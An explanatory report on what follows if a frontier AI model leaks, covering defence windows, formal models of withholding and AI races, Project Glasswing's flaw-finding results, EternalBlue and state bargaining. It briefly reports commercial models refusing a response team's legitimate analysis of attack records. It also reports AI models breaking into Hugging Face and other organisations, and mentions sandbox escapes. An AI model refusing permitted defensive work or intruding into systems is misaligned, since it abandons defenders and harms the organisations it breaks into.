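A few months can also matter to people who will never train a model. A model that finds flaws in software can help a criminal break into a hospital's network, or help the hospital's supplier repair the flaws first. The defence window is the time defenders have to repair weaknesses before attackers can use the same capability. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos. Logan Graham, who leads the company's team for testing dangerous capabilities, told Wired at the time that the world had to prepare for such capabilities to be widely available in 6, 12 or 24 months, according to The News International's *Project Glasswing explained*. A leak could end the defence window in a day, at least against attackers who have the leaked file.

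### What a copy changes for each group

Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, can already find flaws and write exploits, the code that turns a flaw into a break-in. A stolen model would let them do more of both with fewer specialists. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that it was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Nobody was defending the test network, so real targets may be harder.

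Opportunists have a motive but neither the skills nor the connections to get hold of a restricted model. They gain the most from a leak compared with what they had before. Running a model can also be cheap. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* cites AISI's estimates from July 2026 that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures are based on advertised model prices and exclude the operator's time and the work of gaining access to a target. Most opportunists would still have to wait for somebody to host a leaked frontier model, and the model's refusals might deter them until somebody posted a version with the refusals removed.

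In 2024, before models like Mythos, the US government was unsure how much access to an AI model would help hackers. According to *Public Safety*, an assessment by the government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, attack tools had been getting easier to obtain for years, and hackers might not want to spend time reworking their methods around a model.

Defenders have a longer job than attackers, who need only one flaw that somebody has left open. Defenders have to find a flaw, check that it is real, write a repair that doesn't break anything else and publish it, and then every user has to install it.

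Defenders may also find that the AI models they pay for refuse to help. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's response team first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker with commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack code. The team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. This single case doesn't show how often such refusals happen, and nobody has run a controlled comparison.

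### Repairing software and protecting people

Defenders have a great advantage in software because a repair, once written, works on every machine that installs it. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the vendor privately and wait about 90 days before publishing the details. The process can go faster in an emergency. Mosk cites research on flaws that attackers were already using when defenders noticed them. These flaws stay unpatched for a median of 9 days after someone detects the attack, but the mean is 34 days because a few take far longer than most.

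Protecting people from a new virus takes longer than patching software. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first vaccine to have completed a large trial that December, which was exceptionally fast. Making and distributing the doses took longer. If a leaked model helped somebody design a dangerous virus, defenders could use the same model to study it, but they would still have to test a vaccine on people and build up production.

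An attacker who wants a biological weapon also has to produce the pathogen, which takes expertise and laboratory equipment, and NTIA pointed out that this may be a higher barrier than designing the weapon. In 2024 it judged that no model then available offered more help with such weapons than the internet did. That judgment applied only to the models of the time, and the difficulty of production will probably outlast the limits of the models.

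Defenders can use a defence window to fix the particular software flaws a model finds, but with biology they would have to spend it on general preparations, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA and watching for unusual outbreaks. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises run for RAND in which 119 officials, analysts and experts worked through the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The participants ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most urgent capability to build, and both have to be funded years before they are needed.

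### A formal model of who has to wait

Developers usually defend restricting a model by arguing that it gains time. Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* examines who gains that time. If a developer keeps a capable model to itself, sophisticated adversaries will look for an adequate substitute. They might steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through a middleman or wait for a comparable foreign release. Defenders outside the developer's circle, such as small organisations and volunteer programmers, also need a substitute but often have fewer ways to get one.

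Commey gives each group an acquisition rate, λ, and the average wait for a substitute is 1/λ years. The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is exp(−λt).

Commey first compares how long each group has the capability, counting early access for more than late access. If a group finds substitutes at rate λ and the discount rate is ρ, its discounted access time is λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)). This rises with λ, so restriction gives adversaries an access advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. At the baseline discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get about 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders 1.90, out of a possible 2.86. The advantage is modest, and because the waits are random, defenders would still get access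 first about 42% of the time.

Suppose a model adds q to a group's capability, and the group would otherwise find a substitute at rate λ. Making the model public at the start then raises the group's expected capability at time t by q·exp(−λt), where exp(−λt) is the probability that the group would not yet have found a substitute. Opportunists have almost no way of finding one, so their λ is close to zero and they gain nearly all of q.

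| Time since the model became public | Added for sophisticated adversaries | Added for defenders | Added for opportunists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.62q | 0.70q | nearly q |
| 1 year | 0.39q | 0.50q | nearly q |
| 2 years | 0.15q | 0.25q | nearly q |

Adversaries gain less than defenders because more of them would have had a substitute by then. The table assumes that the model is equally useful to everyone. If it were more than about 1.3 times as useful to adversaries as to defenders, adversaries would gain more after one year even at these rates. They would also gain more if defenders were the group that got substitutes faster. In one of Commey's examples, with rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, publication adds 0.82q to the adversaries after a year and 0.22q to the defenders.

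Commey warns that none of this shows that release is better. The opportunists' gain may do more harm than the defenders' gain prevents, and nobody can recall a published model. Commey therefore scores four policies: keeping control, giving selected defenders a head start before publication, publishing with safeguards, and publishing with hardly any safeguards. Under the baseline assumptions, a head start of about 1.7 years scores best, slightly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publication with safeguards scores best in 44%, the head start in 31%, continued control in 18% and publication with hardly any safeguards in 7%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Continued control scores best in 8% of a narrower set of combinations and 32% of a wider one.

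The rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured how long a state or a small hospital takes to find a substitute. The calculation also treats access as all or nothing, keeps each group's rate constant, and assumes that one group's success doesn't affect another's. In the baseline, everyone can use a published model immediately, which is untrue of a model that needs dozens of expensive chips. Commey tests delays between publication and use, and finds that at the baseline, immediate publication with safeguards beats the head start only if defenders get the model working sooner than sophisticated adversaries.

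### The same formula after a leak

Commey counts theft as one way adversaries can get a substitute but does not compare different kinds of leak. The comparison below extends the formula and does not appear in the paper. It uses the baseline rates to show what each event would add after one year, compared with no leak.

| Event | First holder, a sophisticated adversary | Other sophisticated adversaries | Defenders | Opportunists |
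|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret theft | 0.39q | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Public leak | 0.39q | 0.39q | up to 0.50q | nearly q |
| Secret theft, then access for defenders | 0.39q | 0 | up to 0.50q | 0 if the controls hold |

The thief's gain of 0.39q looks small because it is measured at the end of the first year, when the thief would probably have had a substitute anyway. On the day of the theft, the thief gains all of q, while the defenders have gained nothing.

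A public leak gives attackers and defenders access to the same model, but defenders may be less willing to use it. The figure for defenders is therefore an upper limit. At a law-abiding hospital or software company, lawyers would worry about the developer's rights and security staff would worry about what else was in the download, while criminals have neither concern. The developer could remove the legal obstacle by licensing defenders to use the leaked model, or give them a clean copy through its own service.

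The protection a head start gives depends on how quickly defenders turn access into installed repairs. In Commey's baseline, selected defenders take 4.8 months on average. If they get the model a year before the public does, a typical defender has about a 70% chance of deploying protection before a sophisticated adversary finds a substitute. If defenders instead need two years on average and adversaries need three months, the chance falls to 11%, and even an unlimited head start would barely raise it.

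A secret theft cuts the defenders' head start short, but they and the developer may go on believing that most of a year is left. At the baseline pace, just under half of defenders have deployed their protection if the theft happens three months after they first get the model, and none have if it happens on the first day.

Commey does treat the case of a state that already holds a substitute, whether through theft or by other means. Withholding the model then no longer keeps it from that state, but may keep it from defenders. Publishing with safeguards does more good than control if

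extra benefits + harm that defenders prevent − extra misuse > ρ × the one-time cost of irreversible release,

where everything on the left is an amount per year. At the baseline discount rate, the yearly net gain has to exceed 35% of the one-time cost.

This is a condition for publishing the weights, which would also give the model to criminals who had not already got it from the thief. A developer that discovers a theft can instead widen access through its own servers, where its controls still work. That should lead to much less misuse and irreversible harm, so it is easier to justify than publication. The case for wider access is strongest when the thief is likely to attack and defenders can act quickly on what the model finds, as they sometimes can with software. A state that stole the model to speed up its own AI research may not be attacking anyone with it yet, so wider access would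 prevent less harm. The case is weaker still for biological misuse, because defenders could do little with the model quickly, and one malicious customer who got past the controls could do enormous damage.

### What Project Glasswing achieved

Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview, is the closest thing to a real test of giving defenders a model first. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 with 12 launch partners, including itself, most of them large American technology firms. The partners could use the model to search their own and open-source software for flaws. IBM joined in May, and Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in June.

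Mosk used public records of software flaws to compare the 12 partners and IBM with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from its models. The main comparison covers October 2025 to September 2026 and measures how much the number of flaws each group disclosed changed after the launch, so a permanent difference between the groups doesn't affect the result. The comparison depends on the assumption that, without Glasswing, disclosures in both groups would have grown at the same rate.

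The firms with access increased their disclosures by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or 36 extra flaws per firm per month. High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, so the increase wasn't limited to trivial ones. Before the launch, the average firm published about 4 flaws a month that its own staff had found, and afterwards it published 32. When Mosk tested a false start date one year earlier, the effect disappeared, as expected if the programme caused the increase.

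The size of the effect depends on the comparison. Disclosures rose by only about 40% relative to 26 large firms outside China that were not launch partners, and this estimate is much less certain. This comparison has to stop in May 2026 because some of those firms may have gained access in June.

Outside researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, had to compete with Mythos without access to it. Those who had worked only on the partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws there than before, and about two and a half times as many as before in software from other non-Chinese firms. So some of the defensive effort moved to firms without access, although part of the 57% fall may continue an earlier decline.

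The results on attacks are encouraging but weaker. Attackers initially exploited 1.4% of the partners' disclosed flaws within a month, and that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. The share fell because the partners disclosed many more flaws that attackers weren't using. The number of exploited flaws did not change noticeably relative to the large non-Chinese firms. Mosk calls the decline suggestive, and says the data can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

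The study's biggest limitation as evidence about leaks is that it covers a period when the defence window was open and attackers did not have Mythos. It also can't show whether users installed the repairs. Both attackers and defenders have advanced since then. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and says it is better at finding flaws.

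### The pile of unrepaired flaws

Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports more than 10,000 serious flaws found in the first weeks and says that checking, disclosing and patching them now limits progress. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month, so most of what the partners had found was still undisclosed, and much of it was probably still unpatched.

In open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, AI can find flaws faster than people can check and patch them. Mythos flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects. Someone then has to confirm each one, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* reports that 1,596 findings had reached the maintainers by late May. They had patched only 97, according to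 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* notes that some maintainers, already swamped with poor AI-generated reports, asked Anthropic to slow down. Once someone started work on a serious flaw, patching it took about two weeks on average.

By November, Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Since September the total had grown by nearly 12,000 and the number of fixes by 15. The findings included 1,654 duplicates, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. VulnCheck has a commercial interest because it sells information about software flaws. Maintainers may also repair flaws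 without anyone updating Anthropic's list, but the gap is too large for unrecorded fixes to explain most of it. The security writer Bruce Schneier had already complained in the spring that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to check its claims. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he also disputes that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models.

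Mosk, by contrast, found no slowdown in repairs. Vendors fixed flaws reported by one large outside programme about as quickly as before, and Linux distributors still took a median of one day to pass on a fix. The two findings are compatible because Mosk could observe only fixed and disclosed flaws, mostly at firms with large security teams. VulnCheck counted everything Anthropic had reported, including flaws that volunteer maintainers had not yet fixed.

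A leak would make the backlog of unrepaired flaws more dangerous. Whoever held Mythos could use it to search the same software and would probably find many of the same flaws without Anthropic's list, including those that defenders had known about for months and not repaired. Finding flaws faster than people can fix them is still useful, since a known flaw is easier to repair than an unknown one, but it does not by itself protect anyone.

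### EternalBlue: a patch that came first

In 2017 an attack tool called EternalBlue leaked and did enormous damage, even though a fix was available before the leak. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed the tool to exploit a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. EternalBlue was not an AI model, but its history shows that a leaked tool can do great harm when a fix exists but many computers don't yet have it installed.

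| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft publishes a patch for supported versions of Windows | 0 |
| 14 April | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posts EternalBlue online | 31 |
| 12 May | The WannaCry worm begins to spread | 59 |
| 27 June | The NotPetya worm begins to spread | 105 |

The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft after it learned of the loss. Microsoft released a patch a month before the leak, and defenders had another four weeks to install it before the first large attack. That attack, WannaCry, encrypted files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment to unlock them. It spread from machine to machine without anyone clicking on anything. In England it disrupted at least 81 of 236 National Health Service trusts, and hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher,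 slowed it within hours by registering a web address that the worm checked before running.

Many of the victims had not installed the patch. A hospital can't always restart its computers when it wants to, and an update may break an old program that runs a scanner. Other victims used versions of Windows, such as XP, that Microsoft no longer supported for ordinary customers. Microsoft released an emergency patch for some of these versions only after WannaCry had begun.

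NotPetya arrived six weeks later, when the flaw was already well known in the industry. The American and British governments attributed it to the Russian military. Its makers first planted it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It used EternalBlue to reach unpatched machines, but it also stole passwords from infected computers and used them to log in to others, including patched ones. One unpatched computer could therefore be enough to let it into a company that had patched nearly all the rest. The White House later put the worldwide damage at $10 billion.

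EternalBlue exploited a flaw that Microsoft had already identified, so one patch, properly installed, closed it. A leaked AI model could keep looking for new flaws, so no single patch would stop it. Defenders could also use the model, whereas EternalBlue was of little use to them except for testing whether their machines were still vulnerable. EternalBlue ran on an ordinary computer, but most holders of a leaked frontier model would be slowed down by a lack of the chips needed to run it.

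A patch protects people only once it is installed, and for an ordinary person that often depends on whether their phone or laptop updates itself. Someone with automatic updates may benefit from Glasswing without hearing of it. The owner of an old router, or a patient at a hospital that can't take its scanner offline, depends on someone else to fix the device. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) describes a flaw Mythos found in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake bank website. The maintainers have patched the library, but the device makers still have to send the new version to their customers, and some of those companies will have gone out of business.

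## How the developer and rival companies respond

While other companies repair their software, the developer of a leaked model has to limit its own losses. It can charge much more than a model costs to run as long as nobody else sells the same one. After a public leak, hosting companies beyond the reach of its lawyers could offer the model for little more than the price of the computing power. A developer can keep some customers when its competitors are cheaper but less capable. In July 2026 a standard task cost $2.75 on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and two cents on DeepSeek's V4 Flash, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot unveils AI model, fuelling tech rout*, and businesses still paid for the more capable model. But a leaked copy would be as capable as the original, so the developer would have to compete on reliability, support and legal safety.

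A developer loses no sales at first if the theft of its model stays secret. If the theft becomes public later, the developer loses bargaining power with investors and governments. OpenAI and Anthropic both planned to sell shares to the public in 2026, and investors value such companies partly for their lead over rivals, which a theft may have erased. A company that had lost a dangerous model would also find it hard to persuade a government that such models are safest in the company's hands.

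### The developer's options

A company can keep a theft secret only as long as the thief does too. An honest denial can still turn out to be wrong, as Fireworks AI's first account of its breach did. Where the law requires a report, the company can choose only how much more to disclose and how soon.

Disclosure can help rivals protect themselves. When OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that the company found Claude models had broken into three organisations, in one case as early as April. A developer that disclosed a theft might likewise prompt competitors to look for the same intruder. But it would also reveal to them how much it had lost, which gives a company good reason not to disclose a theft unless it is required to.

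After a public leak, the developer could release the model officially. Customers could then use it legally, and defenders would get a clean copy. This makes sense for a model like Miqu, which was old and fairly harmless. Officially releasing a dangerous model would put it on large platforms that might otherwise have blocked it.

A better successor would win back customers and restore the developer's lead, so the developer has a strong reason to release one quickly, with less testing. But the thief may still have access to the developer's systems. Training the successor before cutting off that access risks a second theft, and cutting it off first gives rivals time to catch up.

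### Staff under suspicion, and slower research

Investigators would probably start with the staff, since the thief may have gotten in through an insider or a stolen password. Stricter access limits make another theft harder, but they also make it harder for employees to learn that the company is hiding the first theft. An employee who tells a regulator about a concealed theft can look much like one who is selling secrets in the access records. A company that wants to hear from whistleblowers needs a reporting channel that the investigators don't control.

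Some staff would also object to rushing out a successor. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories accepted that no company could easily slow down alone.

Tighter security hinders safety research in particular. Much of this research involves probing the most capable model available, for example by trying to make it misbehave or by testing the systems that monitor it. Under strict security, fewer people can do this work, and they have to wait for approval to run experiments. Researchers who study a model's internal workings may need to export large amounts of data from it, and security staff may refuse because the data could reveal something about the weights. Work on making models more capable also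 slows down, but it probably depends less on many people having access to the strongest model.

A company that introduces these rules in the weeks after a leak will do it badly. Replacing public software with internal tools, for instance, removes one way for attackers to get in but may open others, because fewer people have used the new tools and found their flaws. Frustrated researchers may also leave and take their knowledge of the company's methods with them. These problems are plausible, but any estimate of their size is a guess.

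### A race in which safety costs speed

How much a leak would lead developers to cut back on safety depends on how they respond to one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple mathematical model of this, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

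A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team must cut its own to just below s − Δ to overtake, and that is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and causes a disaster half the time. If the lead is larger than e, the leader can be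 completely safe.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount, ε, raises a team's chance by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth se. But the added risk lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/n, because it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en). In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take more risks.

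The table shows the chance of disaster under the paper's formulas when μ = 1, meaning that dropping all precautions is worth as much as going from the lowest capability to the highest.

| Enmity and number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, two teams | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
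| e = 0.5, two teams | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, five teams | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always raises the risk, and having more teams usually does too. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, meaning that capability matters much more than risk-taking in winning the race. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They suggest that teams could reduce the danger by building trust, agreeing on common aims or merging.

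### What a leak changes in the model

Armstrong and colleagues' formula for the leader's safety can be extended to cover leaks, which they don't discuss. Suppose enmity is 1 and a leak cuts the leader's advantage from 0.6 to 0.2.

| Event | Who wins | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | The developer | 0.6 | 40% |
| A leak that both sides know about | The developer | 0.2 | 80% |
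| A secret theft | The thief | just under 0.4 | just over 60% |

In this model, the developer keeps its safety at 0.6 after a secret theft because it believes it still has its lead. A thief who knows this can win by lowering its own safety to just below 0.4. If the developer discovers the theft, it cuts its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead. Discovery therefore lets the developer win but makes a disaster more likely.

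A theft could also raise enmity. With a lead of 0.4, raising enmity (e) from 0.5 to 1 cuts the leader's safety from 0.8 to 0.4, even if the thief gains no ground. A public leak may also bring in new teams, but once capabilities are known, these teams affect the leader's choice only if one of them becomes its closest rival.

In this highly simplified model, the race happens once, only the winner can cause a disaster, and companies earn nothing along the way. The result about information also depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. If a small advantage makes victory only slightly more likely, the race is safer when all teams know one another's capabilities than when each knows only its own, because teams that find they are far apart compete less.

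### When catching up makes a laggard more careful

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft from the research organisation GovAI, presents a different model in which the effects of a shrinking lead are less gloomy. Two states each gradually learn more about a risky technology. In every round, a state can wait, deploy the most capable version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. In one example, deploying at the limit of a state's knowledge carries an 11% risk of disaster, while deploying one step below the limit carries a 1% risk.

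A hostile state that is somewhat behind may deploy its best version immediately and accept an 11% risk, because it expects to lose if it waits. If it catches up, it can deploy something equally capable at a 1% risk, so the total risk falls. But a state that is too far behind to have much chance, or that doesn't greatly mind losing, would otherwise have waited, and catching up gives it a reason to start taking risks.

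On this account, the effect of a leak depends on who gets the model. A leak might keep a capable but desperate rival from gambling, or it might make a rival that had no chance competitive. The draft is about states, but companies could face a similar choice between waiting and releasing early.

The calming effect requires the laggard to gain understanding along with capability. In the model, a state that catches up knows as much as the leader and can therefore deploy AI more safely. Someone who steals the weights gets the capability at once, but not the developer's test results or its experience of what goes wrong. The thief may be able to deploy a stronger AI system but not more carefully, and the calming effect would then not occur.

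The developer might try to fix this by sharing its safety methods with whoever holds the model, but Stafford and colleagues show how that could backfire. In an example with low enmity, both states hold back when their most capable version carries a risk of disaster above about 20%. When the risk is below about 17%, both deploy it whether they are ahead, behind or level. A method that reduced the risk from just above 20% to just below 17% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Large safety improvements don't have this problem, and small ones are more likely to help when enmity is high, because hostile states would deploy anyway.

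### Would weak security slow the race?

Some people who worry about AI races doubt that better security would make those races safer. If a rival can quickly copy each new model, the developer gains less by building it first and has less reason to rush. Rivals who can examine each other's best models also don't have to assume the worst about them. The table above gives the second point some support. For two teams with enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 56% when each knows only its own capability to 42% when everyone knows everything, but at maximum enmity it doesn't fall.

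Developers have kept spending heavily on new models even though open-weight models have followed the best closed ones within about four to six months, which is not what the first point predicts. A few months with the best model apparently brings in enough customers and investment to justify the spending. This is only indirect evidence, because a company that loses its lead to an open-weight competitor still has sole control of its own weights, and nobody has seen how companies would invest if thieves regularly took their best models.

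The argument also depends on security staying weak. More likely, a developer builds a model for commercial reasons, a foreign state steals it, and the developer's government then insists on strict security (or takes the company over). Weak security would not have slowed work on the first model, because the developer wasn't thinking about theft. The next models would be well protected, so a lead would again be worth competing for, although the race would restart with a smaller gap between competitors.

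A smaller lead can matter even when the leader progresses much faster. Suppose, for illustration, that a stolen model can do most AI research. The leader needs eight months to turn it into something far more powerful, while the thief, with a fifth of the computing power, needs 40. Each estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three, so the leader might need 24 months and the thief only 13. Because the leader can't rule out losing, it has a reason to hurry. If the thief had first needed 18 months to build such a model itself, it would have needed at least 31 months in total, and the leader could have spent several months on safety without fear of losing.

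Weak security could slow a race only if everyone expected security to stay weak and a stolen copy brought a rival nearly level with the developer. A copy is unlikely to do that for most thieves, because access to chips is unequal. Stafford and colleagues add that if states can't keep secrets, a state with a temporary advantage has a reason to use it before it disappears. The case for strong security is therefore better than the case for weak security, particularly for models that speed up AI research, but it applies to security put in place before a theft.

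### Kimi K3: a public release without the surprise

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows how companies respond when a model close to the best becomes free to download. Moonshot announced the model in mid-July and said it would publish the weights by 27 July, so rivals had more than a week to prepare. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored K3 at 57, against 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*.

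Investors first sold shares in the companies most like Moonshot. The Chinese developer Z.AI fell 28% and MiniMax fell 16%, during a wider fall in technology stocks. Liu's (2026) *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* reports that K3 also revived doubts about Silicon Valley's expensive approach to AI, but that analysts still expected demand for computing power to rise. A similar shock in 2025 had passed fairly quickly. A release by DeepSeek wiped nearly $600 billion off the value of the chip maker Nvidia in one day, but the shares recovered that spring, according to Dagens PS's *Kina slår tillbaka i AI-racet*.

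American developers competed on price. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which roughly matched Fable 5 on coding and office work at half the price, and Google released cheaper models, according to a CNBC report relayed by 凤凰网's *OpenAI大幅降低两款GPT-5.6模型价格* (2026). On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, Luna, by 80% and that of the mid-range Terra by 20%. Terra's output price fell from $15 per million tokens (word fragments), the same as Moonshot charged for K3, to $12. OpenAI did not change the price of its top model, Sol.

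K3 may not have caused all of this. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) credits the cuts to more efficient systems. *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (Axios, 2026) also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese models, and notes that price cuts often come months after a launch, while these came after three weeks.

Customers would benefit from similar price cuts after a leak, but the leaked model's developer would be in a worse position than OpenAI was. K3 was slightly weaker than the best closed models, so their developers could keep their top prices and cut the rest. A developer whose best model leaked would have nothing better to sell until the successor was ready. On the other hand, most established cloud companies would refuse to host a stolen model, whereas they could offer K3 legally.

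### The letter on open weights, and Anthropic's reply

K3 also led companies to lobby Washington, where the Trump administration was considering action against Chinese open-weight models. The administration had accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, The Next Web reports. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others published an open letter asking policymakers not to restrict open weights. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer that had not, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counts more than 70 companies as signatories, and by 3 August there were over 270.

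Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) presents open weights as a source of competition, lower costs and independence from any one supplier. The signatories concede that a developer can't control weights after release. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find flaws and develop safeguards if they can examine a model. They also point out that intruders can breach closed models, so secrecy alone doesn't make AI safe. They want targeted legal remedies for unlawful copying through distillation, but no sweeping limits on the technique.

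Many of the signatories would profit from this policy. Shepard (2026) observes that wider use of open-weight models could increase sales of Nvidia's chips. Fireworks AI, another signatory, earns money by running such models.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post published by the company. He denied ever seeking a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, perhaps in secret, which he said a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models would not prevent. He proposed stricter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because Moonshot allegedly copied its model.

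Amodei disagreed with the signatories about who benefits from open access. He thought it at least as likely that attackers would gain more than defenders, especially in biology, because defences there take so long to build. He also doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", a term for models whose safeguards have been removed so that they no longer refuse requests. Outside researchers may well find better safeguards by studying open models, but they can't stop other users from removing them.

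A leak would strengthen the signatories' case for giving defenders an equally capable model, though the developer could do so without publishing the weights. A thief can take a model months before its planned release, so Amodei's safety tests would help only if they began when the developer first used the model internally. Someone would then already know what the model can do if it is stolen.

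## How governments respond and bargain

When a government learns that a powerful model has leaked, it has to judge how the leak changes the balance of power with its rivals. Political scientists have a standard explanation of how such a change can lead to a conflict that leaves both sides worse off.

### Why a state may fight before it weakens

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be some division of the disputed prize that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such a bargain exists under very broad conditions and gave two main reasons why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach it. The first is that states have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it. The second is the commitment problem, in which a side that will soon be stronger can't credibly promise to keep a bargain it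 makes today.

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. The first state would win 60% of the time, so fighting is worth 50 to it and 30 to its opponent. Any deal that gives the first state between 50 and 70 is better for both than a war.

Suppose the first state's chance will soon fall to 30%. Fighting would then be worth 60 to its opponent, which would leave the first state at most 40. The opponent may promise 55 today, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is stronger. The first state can therefore expect 50 from fighting now or at most 40 later. In general, a declining state may have a reason to fight when the shift in power (here 30) exceeds the combined costs of fighting (20). If its chance fell only to 45%, it could still get up to 55 later, so it might prefer to wait.

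The opponent can sometimes secure peace by making a concession in advance. In the example, conceding just over 10 now would be enough, provided that the opponent couldn't take it back and also conceded the full 40 later. But some concessions change the balance of power. Powell (2006) shows that the same basic mechanism operates in preventive wars, in attacks by states that gain from striking first, and in bargaining over things that affect later bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia at Munich. Access to an advanced AI model could also affect later bargaining power, so a leading state may refuse to share its model with a worried rival even if sharing would keep the peace.

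### What a theft does to the bargain

A theft can start a shift in power or cancel one already under way. The table uses the same numbers for a leading state and its rival.

| Situation | Leader's chance now | Leader's chance later | Who has a reason to fight now |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft, and the leader pulls further ahead | 60% | 90% | The rival |
| A theft lets the rival keep up | 60% | 60% | Neither |
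| A theft lets the rival overtake | 60% | 30% | The leader |

Without a theft, the rival is the declining side. Fighting now is worth 30 to it, and a later deal would give it at most 20. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning here and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A rival that steals the leader's model and keeps up has less to fear. The leader will be angry at losing the 90% it expected, but its position is no worse than today's and a war would gain it nothing. It has a reason to fight only if it expects the rival to keep gaining, for instance by putting the same model to military use faster.

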